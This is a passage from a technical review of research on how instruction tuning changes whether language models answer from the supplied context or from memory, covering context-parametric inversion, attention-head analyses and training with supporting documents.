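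The distinction depends on the loss that the model has on the target response when the document is missing. In the notation of the earlier loss formula, with an average over the response tokens, this is

$$\ell_{\text{no doc}} = -\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t_k \in r} \log P_\theta(t_k \mid i, t_{<k})$$

Goyal and colleagues use *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to this average and therefore ranks the examples in the same order. If the model gives "Argentina" a probability of 0.95 without the overview, the loss is 0.05. If it gives each of the five names from the scores table a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61.

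Some documents are needed only for the start of the answer. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, which is called *teacher forcing*. Suppose the document names a country and the task is to list its five top goalscorers. Predicting the first player requires the document. After that, the model can infer the country from the first player and recall the others. If the first player's name has a probability of 0.01 and the other four have 0.8 each, and each name counts as one token, the average loss is only 1.10. An example that looks like a reading task can therefore mostly train recall.

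To test this explanation, Goyal and colleagues removed the 25% of Alpaca examples on which the model's loss was lowest without the document. Context reliance then barely fell after its initial rise. The same filter eliminated the fall on SQuAD. These experiments are the strongest evidence in the study because they change the suspected cause directly. The smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the result, since context reliance still declined in the earlier run on only 30% of Alpaca.

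After training on the filtered data, however, the model did worse on the standard benchmarks than after training on all of Alpaca. The filter also requires data in which the document is separate from the question, and many instruction-tuning collections mix the two. The 25% threshold is based on rank rather than a natural boundary, so some remaining examples may still have redundant documents. Low loss can reflect predictable wording as well as knowledge of the fact.

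### How the direction of training can reverse

Redundant documents explain why a model might drift towards memory, but not why context reliance rises first. Goyal and colleagues analyse this in a one-layer transformer with one *attention head*, a component that sets how much each input token contributes to the prediction. Each input has a context token $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as Bangkok, Thailand and capital. During training, the correct answer is always $c$.

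Each token contributes a list of scores, one for every possible answer. Let $v(c)$ be the list from the context and $v(s)$ the list from the subject. The model's memory is in $v(s)$: if it has memorised Thailand's capital, the list for Thailand gives Bangkok a high score. The head puts weight $\alpha$ on the context and $1-\alpha$ on the subject, and the proof assumes that it puts none on the relation at the start. The combined scores are

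$$z = \alpha\, v(c) + (1-\alpha)\, v(s)$$

A softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities $p$. This is close to the blend of reading and recall used earlier to explain the training signal, with $\alpha$ in place of $w$, except that the model blends scores instead of probabilities.

The loss is $-\log p_a$, where $a$ is the correct answer. By the chain rule, the direction in which gradient descent moves $\alpha$ is

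$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_j \bigl(\mathbf{1}[j=a] - p_j\bigr)\bigl(v(c)_j - v(s)_j\bigr)$$

The sum covers every possible answer $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[j=a]$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The proof assumes that the context and the subject give the same scores to everything except the correct answer. All the other terms then vanish:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha} = (1-p_a)\,\bigl(v(c)_a - v(s)_a\bigr)$$

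The factor $1-p_a$ is large when the model is still likely to get the example wrong. The other factor is positive if the context supports the answer more strongly than memory does, and negative if memory supports it more strongly. (Training actually adjusts the weights that produce $\alpha$, which multiplies the expression by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. That is positive, so the direction is unchanged.)

In a context-critical example, memory does not make any one answer more likely than the others, so training on it raises $\alpha$, and with it the model's reliance on context. In a non-context-critical example, the proof assumes that memory is initially the stronger source, so training on it lowers $\alpha$. Whether $\alpha$ rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

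A small invented case shows how the balance can change. Suppose there are 100 possible answers and equal numbers of the two kinds of example. The context always gives the correct answer a score of 3. Memory gives it 8 in the non-context-critical examples and 0 in the context-critical ones, and every other score is 0. If all examples share the same $\alpha$, the formula gives:

| Weight on the context, $\alpha$ | Context-critical: $p_a$ | Pull | Non-context-critical: $p_a$ | Pull | Sum of pulls |
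|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4% | +2.87 | 71% | −1.44 | +1.43 |
| 0.72 | 8% | +2.76 | 45% | −2.74 | about 0 |
| 0.90 | 13% | +2.61 | 25% | −3.75 | −1.14 |

At $\alpha = 0.50$ the model already does well on the examples it remembers, so they have little influence on training, which moves attention to the context. This reduces the weight on memory, so the probability of the remembered answers drops from 71% to 25%, and the influence of those examples more than doubles. The context-critical examples have improved a little, so their influence has weakened. If $\alpha$ has reached 0.90, the next update moves it back towards memory.

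In a conflict test, the context supports one answer, $c$, and memory another, $a$. Goyal and colleagues track the context's share of the probability that goes to these two answers:

$$M_C = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_a} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,z_a - z_c}}$$

This corresponds, for a single question, to one minus the memorisation ratio. With the scores above, $z_c = 3\alpha$ and $z_a = 8(1-\alpha)$. The context's share rises from 8% when $\alpha$ is 0.50 to 87% when it is 0.90, then drops to 69% if $\alpha$ falls back to 0.80. Fairly small shifts in attention can therefore change the results of a conflict test substantially.

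Training examples with no document make the model rely less on context. Goyal and colleagues prove that adding a memorised fact as a question with no document increases the pull towards subjects in the first update and leaves the pull towards contexts unchanged.

### What the proof leaves out

The reversal in the theorem depends on a suitable learning rate, the number that sets the size of each update. In the invented case, very small updates would carry $\alpha$ up to about 0.72, where the pulls balance, and it would stay there. It would never fall. To get a rise followed by a fall, the first update has to overshoot that point. The theorem states that some learning rate, written $\eta^*$, produces the reversal after exactly one update. It does not establish that this happens at the learning rates that developers use, or over hundreds of updates. (The full proof also allows attention to differ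 slightly between examples. It chooses a step large enough to push attention in the context-critical examples close to its maximum, where their gradient almost disappears.)

The theorem makes other assumptions that don't match real models. The tiny transformer takes three-token inputs, and each subject appears in the training data only once. The tokens' internal representations are at right angles to one another, apart from one direction that all subjects share and another that all contexts share. Attention starts equally divided between context and subject. The *value weights*, which turn tokens into the score lists $v(c)$ and $v(s)$, stay fixed in the main theorem. Real models have dozens of layers, and in the later ones a subject's representation already contains information from the document.

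Context reliance might also fall more gradually if the value weights are allowed to change. Goyal and colleagues prove that the first update on a context-critical example then also makes its subject a better predictor of the answer. The model begins to memorise the fact, and the example becomes less context-critical. If this continued over many updates, the balance point would itself shift towards memory, and context reliance could fall without any overshoot. This is an inference, as their proof covers only the first update.

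The researchers also measured attention in one of the full-sized runs, which trained on Alpaca. Attention to the context, averaged over all layers, rose and then fell. This fits the theory, but they present it only as a correlation, because attention in a deep network does not cleanly separate the use of a document from the use of memory. The main evidence for the explanation is therefore the filtering experiments, with the theory as a possible mechanism.

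### Remedies and their costs

If training on redundant documents makes the model rely more on memory, training on documents that contradict its memory should reverse the effect. Goyal and colleagues tested this by adding passages with substituted entities, built using Longpre and colleagues' method, to the instruction-tuning data. When they added passages equal to 10% of the original Alpaca data, counterfactual accuracy improved markedly on CF_Bio but not at all on CF_Quotes. CF_Bio resembles the added data because both put a wrong name in a passage, whereas CF_Quotes requires the model to depart from a memorised phrase. The model appears to have learned to handle one type of conflict rather than to prefer the prompt in general.

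The same change cut accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues explain that SQuAD's passages agree with the facts, while counterfactual training discourages factual answers. This explanation seems incomplete, because a model that took its answers from the passage would do well on both kinds of passage. The drop suggests that the added data taught something other than careful reading. With TULU, where the additions made up only 1% of the data, SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly, but performance on CF_Bio improved very little and context reliance continued to decline.

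The other remedy is to update only the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes, and leave the value weights unchanged, since they may store new facts during fine-tuning. This improved counterfactual accuracy on CF_World_Facts, but not on CF_Bio or CF_Quotes, and it can lower scores on the standard benchmarks. With most of the network frozen, the model is less able to learn the other things that instruction tuning is supposed to teach.

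Training entirely on tasks that depend on a document can also weaken instruction following. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) further trained Vicuna-7B, a model already tuned on user conversations, on such tasks. The model's answers became more faithful to the supplied text, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers accounted for only part of the fall, since scores also dropped considerably on examples where answer length stayed about the same.

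### Chat templates and attention to the user's text

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related decline using the *needle-in-a-haystack* test, which hides one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks for the information in it. Their sentence was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The test measures whether a model can find information in its prompt, but not whether it relies on the prompt or its memory when they conflict, because the rest of the text doesn't contradict the sentence and memory is unlikely to supply a strong rival answer.

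In six of the eight open models tested, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned version recovered a smaller share of key words than the pretrained version. The loss was usually a few percentage points, but one model fell from 100% to 84.7%.

Much of the loss came with the *chat template*, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. Without the markers in the prompt, the model that had dropped to 84.7% recovered to 99.3% with the same weights, and Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from 92.1% to 95.8%. The models could therefore still find the sentence after instruction tuning, but they used that ability less when the markers identified the text as a user's message.

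With the template in place, the models also gave less attention to the user's tokens and more to the assistant's. Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse this shift in two Llama-2 models by reducing attention to everything except the user's text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, less than half of the gain from removing the template. The same model's score on DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, fell slightly, from 46.2 to 45.8. The attention shift may contribute to the problem, but these results give little reason to think it is the whole cause.

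Like Goyal and colleagues, they suspected training examples that a model can answer from memory, but they identified them by attention instead of loss. For a response $Y$ and the user's text $X$ up to that point, their score is

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\max_{h}\sum_{x \in X}\text{Att}_h(y,x)$$

$\text{Att}_h(y,x)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the user's token $x$ at the response token $y$. In one middle layer, the method takes the attention from the head that attends most to the user's text and averages it over the response to get a score. Instructions that score above 0.6 count as context-dependent. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT (a collection of user conversations) did, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM.

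This scarcity is compatible with the earlier finding that training only on examples with documents does not prevent the decline, because the two studies count different things. An example can include a document and still need very little attention to it, so a dataset in which every example has a document may contain few context-dependent examples. Attention and loss without the document are both imperfect measures. A model can attend closely to a document it doesn't need, and a low loss without the document does not show that the model ignores the document when it is present.

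Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps all the training data but appends a special token to each context-dependent instruction. A user can later add the same token to a prompt that calls for close reading. In tests on three pretrained models and three datasets, SQuAD scores improved in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The largest gain on the needle test was for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, where recall rose from 33.8% to 70.1%. But that model's rating on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored by GPT-4, fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. MT-Bench ratings also fell in two other combinations and rose in the remaining six. The researchers warn that the token may also become associated with other features of the marked examples, such as their style, especially when there are few of them.

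The chat-template result raises the question of whether the template also contributes to context-parametric inversion. Goyal and colleagues tested their models with the templates used in fine-tuning, so running the three conflict sets with and without the template would help to answer it. If the decline in their conflict tests also shrank without the template, it would be partly a behaviour that models learn for conversations. If it did not, finding a sentence in the context and accepting one that contradicts what the model learned in training would probably be separate problems.

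### Evidence from newer models

Later experiments suggest that the inversion depends on the model, the training data and the form of the context. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the data for OLMo 2, a more recent open model, and tested it on the conflict sets of Goyal and colleagues. The model gave the context's answer roughly 80% to 90% of the time throughout supervised fine-tuning and a further stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Results from one small model cannot overturn the earlier findings, but they show that a large fall is not inevitable.

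Average reliance on context can also stay steady while the model changes which passages it follows. As supervised fine-tuning progressed, Llama-3.2-1B became more likely to use passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question, and relatively less likely to use others. Wangsajaya and colleagues found the same tendency in all four models they studied. Readability is a poor guide to whether a passage is relevant or true. A developer who tests a model on clear passages could see no loss of context reliance even if the model neglects badly written ones.

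Comparisons of finished models give mixed results. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found that instruction-tuned versions tended to accept false statements in the prompt less often than pretrained versions, with Qwen3-8B as an exception. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports a similar gap for terse false statements, but the gap nearly disappears when a coherent passage supports the false answer. This second result is hard to reconcile with the fall on CF_World_Facts, where most of the passages are coherent, unless the newer models' training differs in some important way.

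Fine-tuning can also leave a model too dependent on its documents. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each with eight documents, and varied how many of the documents came from the subject of the exam. Models trained with more documents on the subject did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse when the test documents were misleading or missing.

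## Base and instruction-tuned models compared from the inside

*Rewired or Gated?* looks inside three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B, to find out whether instruction tuning builds a new way of resolving conflicts or adjusts parts that pretraining already produced. A model's answers alone cannot show which is happening. The paper compares each base model with the developer's released instruction-tuned version, so it would miss any rise and fall in context reliance during tuning.

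### Heads that promote one answer or the other

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head adds the information it collects to the model's running representation of the current token. The model computes its scores for the next token from the final representation, so researchers can estimate how much each head adds to the score of a particular answer.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, did this for prompts that give London as the capital of Poland. If $h$ is a head's contribution and $u$ is the vector that the model uses to score a word, the head's preference between the two answers is

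$$d = h \cdot u_{\text{London}} - h \cdot u_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

A head that adds 2 to London's score and 0.5 to Warsaw's has $d = 1.5$, so it promotes the context's answer. A head with negative $d$ promotes the remembered answer. In Pythia-1.4B, one head consistently promoted remembered capitals. When the researchers multiplied its signal by −0.7, the model gave the context's answer to 88% of the prompts and the remembered answer to 4%.

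In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) call the two kinds *context heads* and *memory heads*. They traced the process in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Information about the question first reaches the last token of the prompt. In the middle and later layers, context heads then copy the answer given in the prompt, while memory heads retrieve the remembered answer, largely from the name of the country. On average across eight models, switching off selected context heads raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off memory heads raised the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

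Which of the two labels fits a head can depend on the prompt. When Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed one head from Gemma-2B in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, the probability of the context's answer rose by 0.13 when the false claim was a single sentence but fell by 0.17 when it was a fluent passage. Two of the four heads with the largest effects on single-sentence conflicts reversed in this way.

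### One false sentence or a fluent passage

*Rewired or Gated?* takes its conflicts from ParaConflict, the dataset that Li and colleagues built. The terse version of a prompt states that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, then starts the same sentence again for the model to complete. The fluent version adds invented support, such as a government website that lists Tokyo as the capital. The researchers measured the share of prompts on which each model gave the context's answer:

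| Model | Terse: base | Terse: tuned | Fluent: base | Fluent: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

On terse claims, tuning lowered context reliance by 41 to 50 percentage points. The tuned models mostly switched to the remembered answer. They were also more likely to give neither the context's answer nor the remembered one, but for Gemma this happened on only 48 of 870 prompts.

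The results with fluent passages suggest that tuning doesn't make models distrust context in general. The tuned models rejected most bare false claims but accepted at least 88% of the same claims when a passage supported them. Tuning therefore gives little protection against well-written misinformation. It could also make a model ignore a short, true update. For example, a tuned model might accept AFP's full report about Ciudad de la Paz but reject a single line naming the city as the capital. The experiment doesn't test this, because every claim in it is false.

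The researchers conclude that the added scepticism is specific to terse claims, but the base models' scores on fluent passages were so close to 100% that a general shift towards memory would barely show. For Llama, tuning cut the odds of the context's answer on terse claims from about 2.1 to 1 to 0.36 to 1, a factor of 5.8. If tuning had cut the odds on fluent passages by the same factor, context reliance would still have been about 91%. It was actually 95.4%, so the effect was weaker on fluent passages, but by less than the raw percentages suggest. Tuning also had a substantial effect on Qwen, which went from accepting every fluent passage to resisting about one in eight.

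The fluent prompt also repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with a question and the start of an answer, whereas the terse prompt has no question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that both features matter. When they gave the Pythia models the same false sentence twice, every model preferred the context's answer on at least 85% of prompts. With one copy, the 2.8-billion-parameter model did so on only 29%. The post-trained Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time when the prompt ended in a question, but 71% of the time when it ended in a sentence to complete. Repetition and the question format may therefore explain part of the gap between terse and fluent prompts.

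Other model families behave differently. On fluent passages, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the three Ministral-3 Instruct models gave the context's answer 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 97% for their base versions. Tuning therefore made models in that family substantially more resistant to fluent falsehoods. On terse claims, the post-trained Qwen3-8B followed the context 71% of the time, compared with 39% for its base version.

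How far tuning reduces reliance on context also depends on how a short claim is worded, so a single overall figure would hide differences. Du and colleagues found that the gap between base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-12B was widest for statements that expressed certainty or doubt, such as "definitely" or "might be". In Llama-3.2-1B, the base version followed such statements much more than the tuned version did, but followed claims attributed to a source much less.

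### The same heads before and after tuning

To find the heads that matter in a conflict, *Rewired or Gated?* ranks them by how much a small change in each head's output would shift the difference between the two answers' scores. The researchers ranked context heads and memory heads in the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model and compared the top tens. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share nine heads contain eleven different heads, so the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82.

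They also compared the most important connections, meaning the paths by which one component's output feeds into another. The counts of shared items below follow from the published overlaps:

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context heads shared, of 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Memory heads shared, of 10 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average head overlap | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Connections shared, of 50 | 38 | 28 | 35 |
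| Connection overlap | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Two randomly chosen sets of ten heads would rarely share more than one. The researchers decided before the comparison that an overlap above 0.6 would mean tuning had kept the same heads and reweighted them, which they call *gating*. An overlap below 0.3 would mean that largely new heads had replaced them, which they call *rewiring*. All three models met the threshold for gating, but Qwen did so narrowly, since one fewer shared memory head would have lowered its average to 0.55. On fluent prompts, a ranking that combined both kinds of head gave overlaps of 0.67 for Llama and Gemma and 1.00 for Qwen.

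Connections changed more than heads did. Under the researchers' rule, however, the connections could determine only the type of gating, not change the overall conclusion. Llama counts as "strict gating", while Qwen and Gemma fall between preserved and rewired connections. These labels depend on how many connections are compared. The overlap is 0.67 for all three models with the top ten connections, but between 0.35 and 0.47 with the top 1,000.

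The heads' roles and positions in the network also changed little. The researchers gave each head an index from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head. Only two or three heads per model changed sign, and the average shift was less than 0.05. The important heads remained in the later layers, where Jin and colleagues had found them, and their median position moved by at most two layers.

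### Switching the heads off

A head can rank highly without causing the answer, so the researchers amplified the context heads' outputs, replaced them with average values, or set them to zero, then did the same to the memory heads. They predicted in advance whether each change would raise or lower context reliance. With six interventions on each of six models (three base and three tuned), all 36 results went in the predicted direction.

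The calculation in the paper puts the chance of this at one in $2^{36}$, about 69 billion, but it treats the 36 results as independent. They are not, since several are versions of the same intervention on the same heads. The sizes of the effects are more informative. Replacing the outputs of the top five context heads with averages had these effects on context reliance:

| Model | Base | Proportional fall | Tuned | Proportional fall |
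|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5% → 36.5% | 46% | 26.3% → 16.3% | 38% |
| Qwen | 64.5% → 23.5% | 64% | 22.0% → 10.0% | 55% |
| Gemma | 87.0% → 4.0% | 95% | 36.9% → 2.9% | 92% |

Context reliance falls by far fewer percentage points in the tuned models, which relied less on context to begin with, but the proportional falls are similar. This suggests that context heads function in much the same way before and after tuning. The same intervention on random sets of five heads from the later layers changed context reliance by no more than 3 points on average, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads.

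The evidence is weaker for the memory heads. Suppressing the top five raised context reliance by 4 to 25 points, but in Llama, suppressing some random sets of heads had at least as large an effect. If tuning worked mainly by strengthening the memory heads, suppressing them in a tuned model should undo most of its shift towards memory. Suppressing them reversed only about 10% of the fall in context reliance with terse claims for Llama, 35% for Qwen and 50% for Gemma.

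The study therefore gives good evidence that tuning preserved the important heads, but it doesn't show which change made the models favour memory. The researchers infer reweighting because the heads stayed the same while the behaviour changed. Their index of head roles can't confirm this, because it compares a head's pull towards each answer and would stay the same if tuning halved both pulls. Tuning might have weakened the context heads, strengthened many minor memory heads, or altered the information that reaches both kinds. A more direct test would be to copy head outputs from a base model into its tuned version and check whether reliance on context returned. The researchers leave such cross-model experiments to future work.

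### Support from other studies

Experiments on somewhat larger models also suggest that fine-tuning preserves much of what models learn in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how models keep track of which object is where. Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, used roughly the same attention heads as the original. Two other fine-tuned versions kept those heads but needed additional components to reach their full performance.

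Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) compared where Llama-3.1-8B processes facts before and after tuning, and found that the locations correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Internal representations of facts that they copied from the base model into the tuned one almost always still worked. Copying in the other direction often failed, so tuning had also added representations that the base model could not use.

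In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied what determines whether a model answers from context or from memory. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow instructions about which source to use, then found a single direction in its layer-16 representations that controlled the choice. Setting the value along this direction also worked in the original Instruct model, which answered correctly under both the context and memory settings on 73% of test items, with no instruction in the prompt. In the base model, the method worked well when the prompt contained ten worked examples but scored 0% without them. It was also relatively ineffective in a base model they had fine-tuned separately.

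These results qualify the claim in *Rewired or Gated?* that tools for controlling heads in a base model should transfer to its tuned version. The study did not test this. Even within a base model, a tool that works on terse conflicts may be much less effective on fluent ones. When Li and colleagues applied Jin and colleagues' method to the base Llama-3-8B, the model gave the true answer on 78.1% of terse conflicts but only 39.2% of fluent ones.

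### Limits of the comparison

The three models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the effect of tuning can reverse with model size. On questions about book authors, Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training reduced remembered answers by 60 points in Qwen3-8B but increased them by 7 points in Qwen3-14B.

The internal measurements also require each answer to be a single token. This requirement removed every question about authors and company founders, leaving 764 of ParaConflict's 2,146 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Sport accounts for 70% of the remaining prompts for Llama and Qwen and 61% for Gemma, while only 20 of the prompts for Llama and Qwen are about capitals. The result may therefore reflect how these models handle facts about athletes more than how they handle facts in general.

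The form of the prompts also limits the findings in two ways. The researchers could trace connections only for terse claims, because their method can't align prompts in which the false answer appears several times. They also gave both versions of each model plain text without a chat template. This kept the inputs identical but tested the tuned models outside their usual format, and templates can affect how well a model uses its prompt.

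The researchers compared released models rather than training their own, so they can't tell which part of the developers' training caused the large fall on terse claims. The cause could be the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, later training on human preferences, or training against false premises.

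## Training examples with and without a supporting document

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same 29,000 instructions and responses, varying only whether supporting documents were attached. They then gave both versions of each model the same test questions. The versions trained with documents were much more likely to follow a passage that contradicted the known answer, but they did worse when given no passage.

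### The one difference in the loss

In the notation used earlier, the losses on a single example with $n$ response tokens are

$$\ell_{\text{without}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(t_k \mid i, t_{<k}), \qquad \ell_{\text{with}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(t_k \mid i, c, t_{<k})$$

The only difference is that the second model can see the document $c$ when it predicts each token of the same response.

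A rough calculation shows how including a supporting document in a training example could reduce what the model memorises. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability $p$ of 0.01 from memory and 0.9 after reading the document. Without the document, the loss on that answer is 4.61, and the gradient on the answer's logit has magnitude $1-p = 0.99$. With the document, the loss is 0.11 and the gradient's magnitude is 0.10. Because reading the document already removes most of the error, the example provides little training signal for memorising the fact.

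### Results with a passage in the prompt

The largest gains were on NQ Conflict, which pairs questions from Natural Questions with passages that support a counterfactual answer. The score is the share of responses that contain the passage's answer. It is one of 11 datasets in the study's overall average:

| Model | NQ Conflict: trained without documents | NQ Conflict: trained with documents | Average: without | Average: with |
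|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 72.3 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 66.5 |

Without NQ Conflict, the average gains fall to 4.8, 3.0 and 5.7 points, compared with 21.0, 11.6 and 12.8 on NQ Conflict itself. This makes sense if the passages in most of the other datasets agree with what the model remembers, because it can then answer correctly from memory even when it reads the passage poorly. Larger models trained with LoRA also improved on NQ Conflict, with Qwen 2.5 rising from 60.5 to 79.5 at 14 billion parameters and from 65.2 to 83.1 at 32 billion.

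Training with documents lowered the score in five of the 33 comparisons. Llama 2 fell from 69.8 to 60.2 on T-REx, which tests facts about how entities are related, and from 82.3 to 81.0 on SWDE, which tests the extraction of information from web pages. Llama 3.1 fell from 48.0 to 46.2 on the ordinary Natural Questions. Qwen 2.5 fell from 60.0 to 54.2 on HotpotQA and from 62.7 to 60.5 on SQuAD. Each drop was on a different dataset, so the results don't suggest that training with documents hurts one particular type of task.

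The NQ Conflict scores measure how often a model gives the passage's answer (counterfactual accuracy), but not how often it gives the remembered one (parametric accuracy). After training without documents, Llama 2 failed to give the passage's answer on 45.9% of the questions, but those responses could be remembered facts, made-up answers or refusals. The scoring is also lenient, since a response that mentions both answers counts as correct.

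These gains can be reconciled with the finding that documents which agree with a model's memory can teach it to ignore its context, even though most of the documents here did agree with what the models already knew. Goyal and colleagues followed each model through training, whereas Lee and colleagues compared finished models. When a model is fine-tuned with documents, its reliance on context could peak and then fall, but still end up higher than that of a model fine-tuned without them.

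The results depend on leaving the documents out of the loss. In the main experiments, each document came just before the sentence of the response that it supported. Moving the documents into the instruction barely changed Llama 3.1's score on NQ Conflict, from 72.3 to 72.1. When the loss also covered the documents' own tokens, the score dropped to 47.0, below the 60.7 for training without documents. Lee and colleagues suggest that this loss leads the model to memorise the documents instead of learning to use them. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports 67.0 for the same setting. In both versions, including the documents in the loss lowers the score, but only in the later version does it fall below the score for training without documents.

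Training with documents did not noticeably harm general ability. In the earlier version of the study, Llama 3.1 averaged 68.4 across eight tests of language and reasoning when trained with documents and 68.2 when trained without them. These tests don't measure how well a model follows open-ended instructions, the ability that declined in *Dancing in Chains*.

The greater reliance on supplied information extended to pictures. Lee and colleagues built image-reading models from both versions of each language model and gave them identical further training. In detailed captions from the Llama 3.1 pair, 57.2% of stated facts were correct for the version trained with documents, compared with 52.6% for the version trained without them. One model built on a version trained without documents described two people beside an arcade machine in a picture that contained nobody.

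### Where the training facts end up

When the prompt contained no passage, the versions trained with documents scored lower than those trained without them. They may have lost knowledge during fine-tuning, the explanation *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* favours. Or the versions trained without documents may have learned more, because they had to produce 29,000 responses without a document to draw on.

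Lee and colleagues made a counterfactual copy of the training data. GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question, except for true-or-false questions, where the researchers reversed the answer. GPT-4o then wrote a passage of about 100 words in the style of Wikipedia to support each wrong answer, and a fresh GPT-4o session checked that it did. The researchers trained four models, one for each combination of original or counterfactual facts, with or without documents. They then turned 1,000 of the training examples into fill-in-the-blank questions and asked the models for both the original and the counterfactual facts, with and without a passage.

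The model trained on counterfactual facts without documents memorised many of them and forgot many of the original facts. The model trained on the same counterfactual facts with documents memorised fewer and kept more of its original knowledge. When a passage was present at test time, the models trained with documents did better whether the passage was true or false.

This suggests that fine-tuning stores facts in the weights mainly when the model has to produce them without a document. A developer who wants a model to remember new facts should therefore include examples without documents. The result is also evidence that forgetting doesn't fully explain the lower scores without a passage, because the documents protected the model's existing knowledge in this experiment.

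A model with low closed-book accuracy may still have the facts it misses in its weights. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model can retrieve a fact when asked one way and fail when asked another. For this reason, a model that always had a document in training may have trouble with a question asked without one.

The kind of document also matters. The earlier version of the study also trained Llama 2 with documents about invented entities, and that model scored 47.0 on NQ Conflict, below the 54.1 for training without documents. Training with counterfactual documents gave 62.6, and training with the original documents gave 75.1. These results suggest that unfamiliar facts alone don't make a model rely on its context, since the original documents had the most familiar facts but helped most. However, GPT-4o wrote the counterfactual and invented-entity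 passages, so differences in style may have affected the results.

### Attention and hidden states

Lee and colleagues also gave the two versions of Llama 3.1 passages from Natural Questions and recorded which part of the input received the most attention for each token of a response. In the version trained with documents, it was the passage for 60.6% of tokens, compared with 23.6% in the version trained without them. In the version trained without documents, it was most often the text the model had already generated (51.1% of tokens, compared with 31.7% in the other version).

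They then ran each model with and without the passage and measured the cosine similarity between the two runs' hidden states, the internal representations at each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.83 for the model trained without documents and 0.55 for the model trained with them, so the passage changed the second model's hidden states more.

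Both measurements fit the idea that training with documents makes a model use its context more. But they are correlational, like the attention measurements of Goyal and colleagues, and a passage can change a model's hidden states without determining its answer.

### Relevant documents or just familiar ones

The versions trained without documents never saw a passage in fine-tuning, so part of their disadvantage could come from an unfamiliar format. Experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues help separate this effect from the usefulness of the documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology, with eight one-sentence documents per question. All eight supported the right answer for some models and came from a different subject for others, so both groups became used to seeing documents.

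The table gives the share of new questions that the models answered correctly, with the figure for training on irrelevant documents first and relevant documents second:

| Qwen3 model | No documents at test | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 28.6% → 23.2% | 47.7% → 73.8% | 25.6% → 8.9% |
| 1.7B | 40.6% → 37.0% | 68.5% → 79.6% | 32.2% → 17.7% |
| 4B | 54.4% → 49.1% | 81.2% → 87.8% | 39.0% → 22.3% |
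| 8B | 57.6% → 55.9% | 84.1% → 89.7% | 41.5% → 23.5% |
| 14B | 64.7% → 58.4% | 86.3% → 89.8% | 43.0% → 28.5% |

These scores always count the true answer as correct. A low score in the last column therefore suggests that the model followed its documents, while a high score suggests this on NQ Conflict.

Whenever test questions came with documents, models trained with irrelevant documents scored within 2 points of models trained with none, so familiarity with the format made little difference. Models trained with relevant documents might have needed some text before the question to recall an answer. To test this, the researchers put eight irrelevant documents before each question, and these models' accuracy stayed within half a point of their score without documents.

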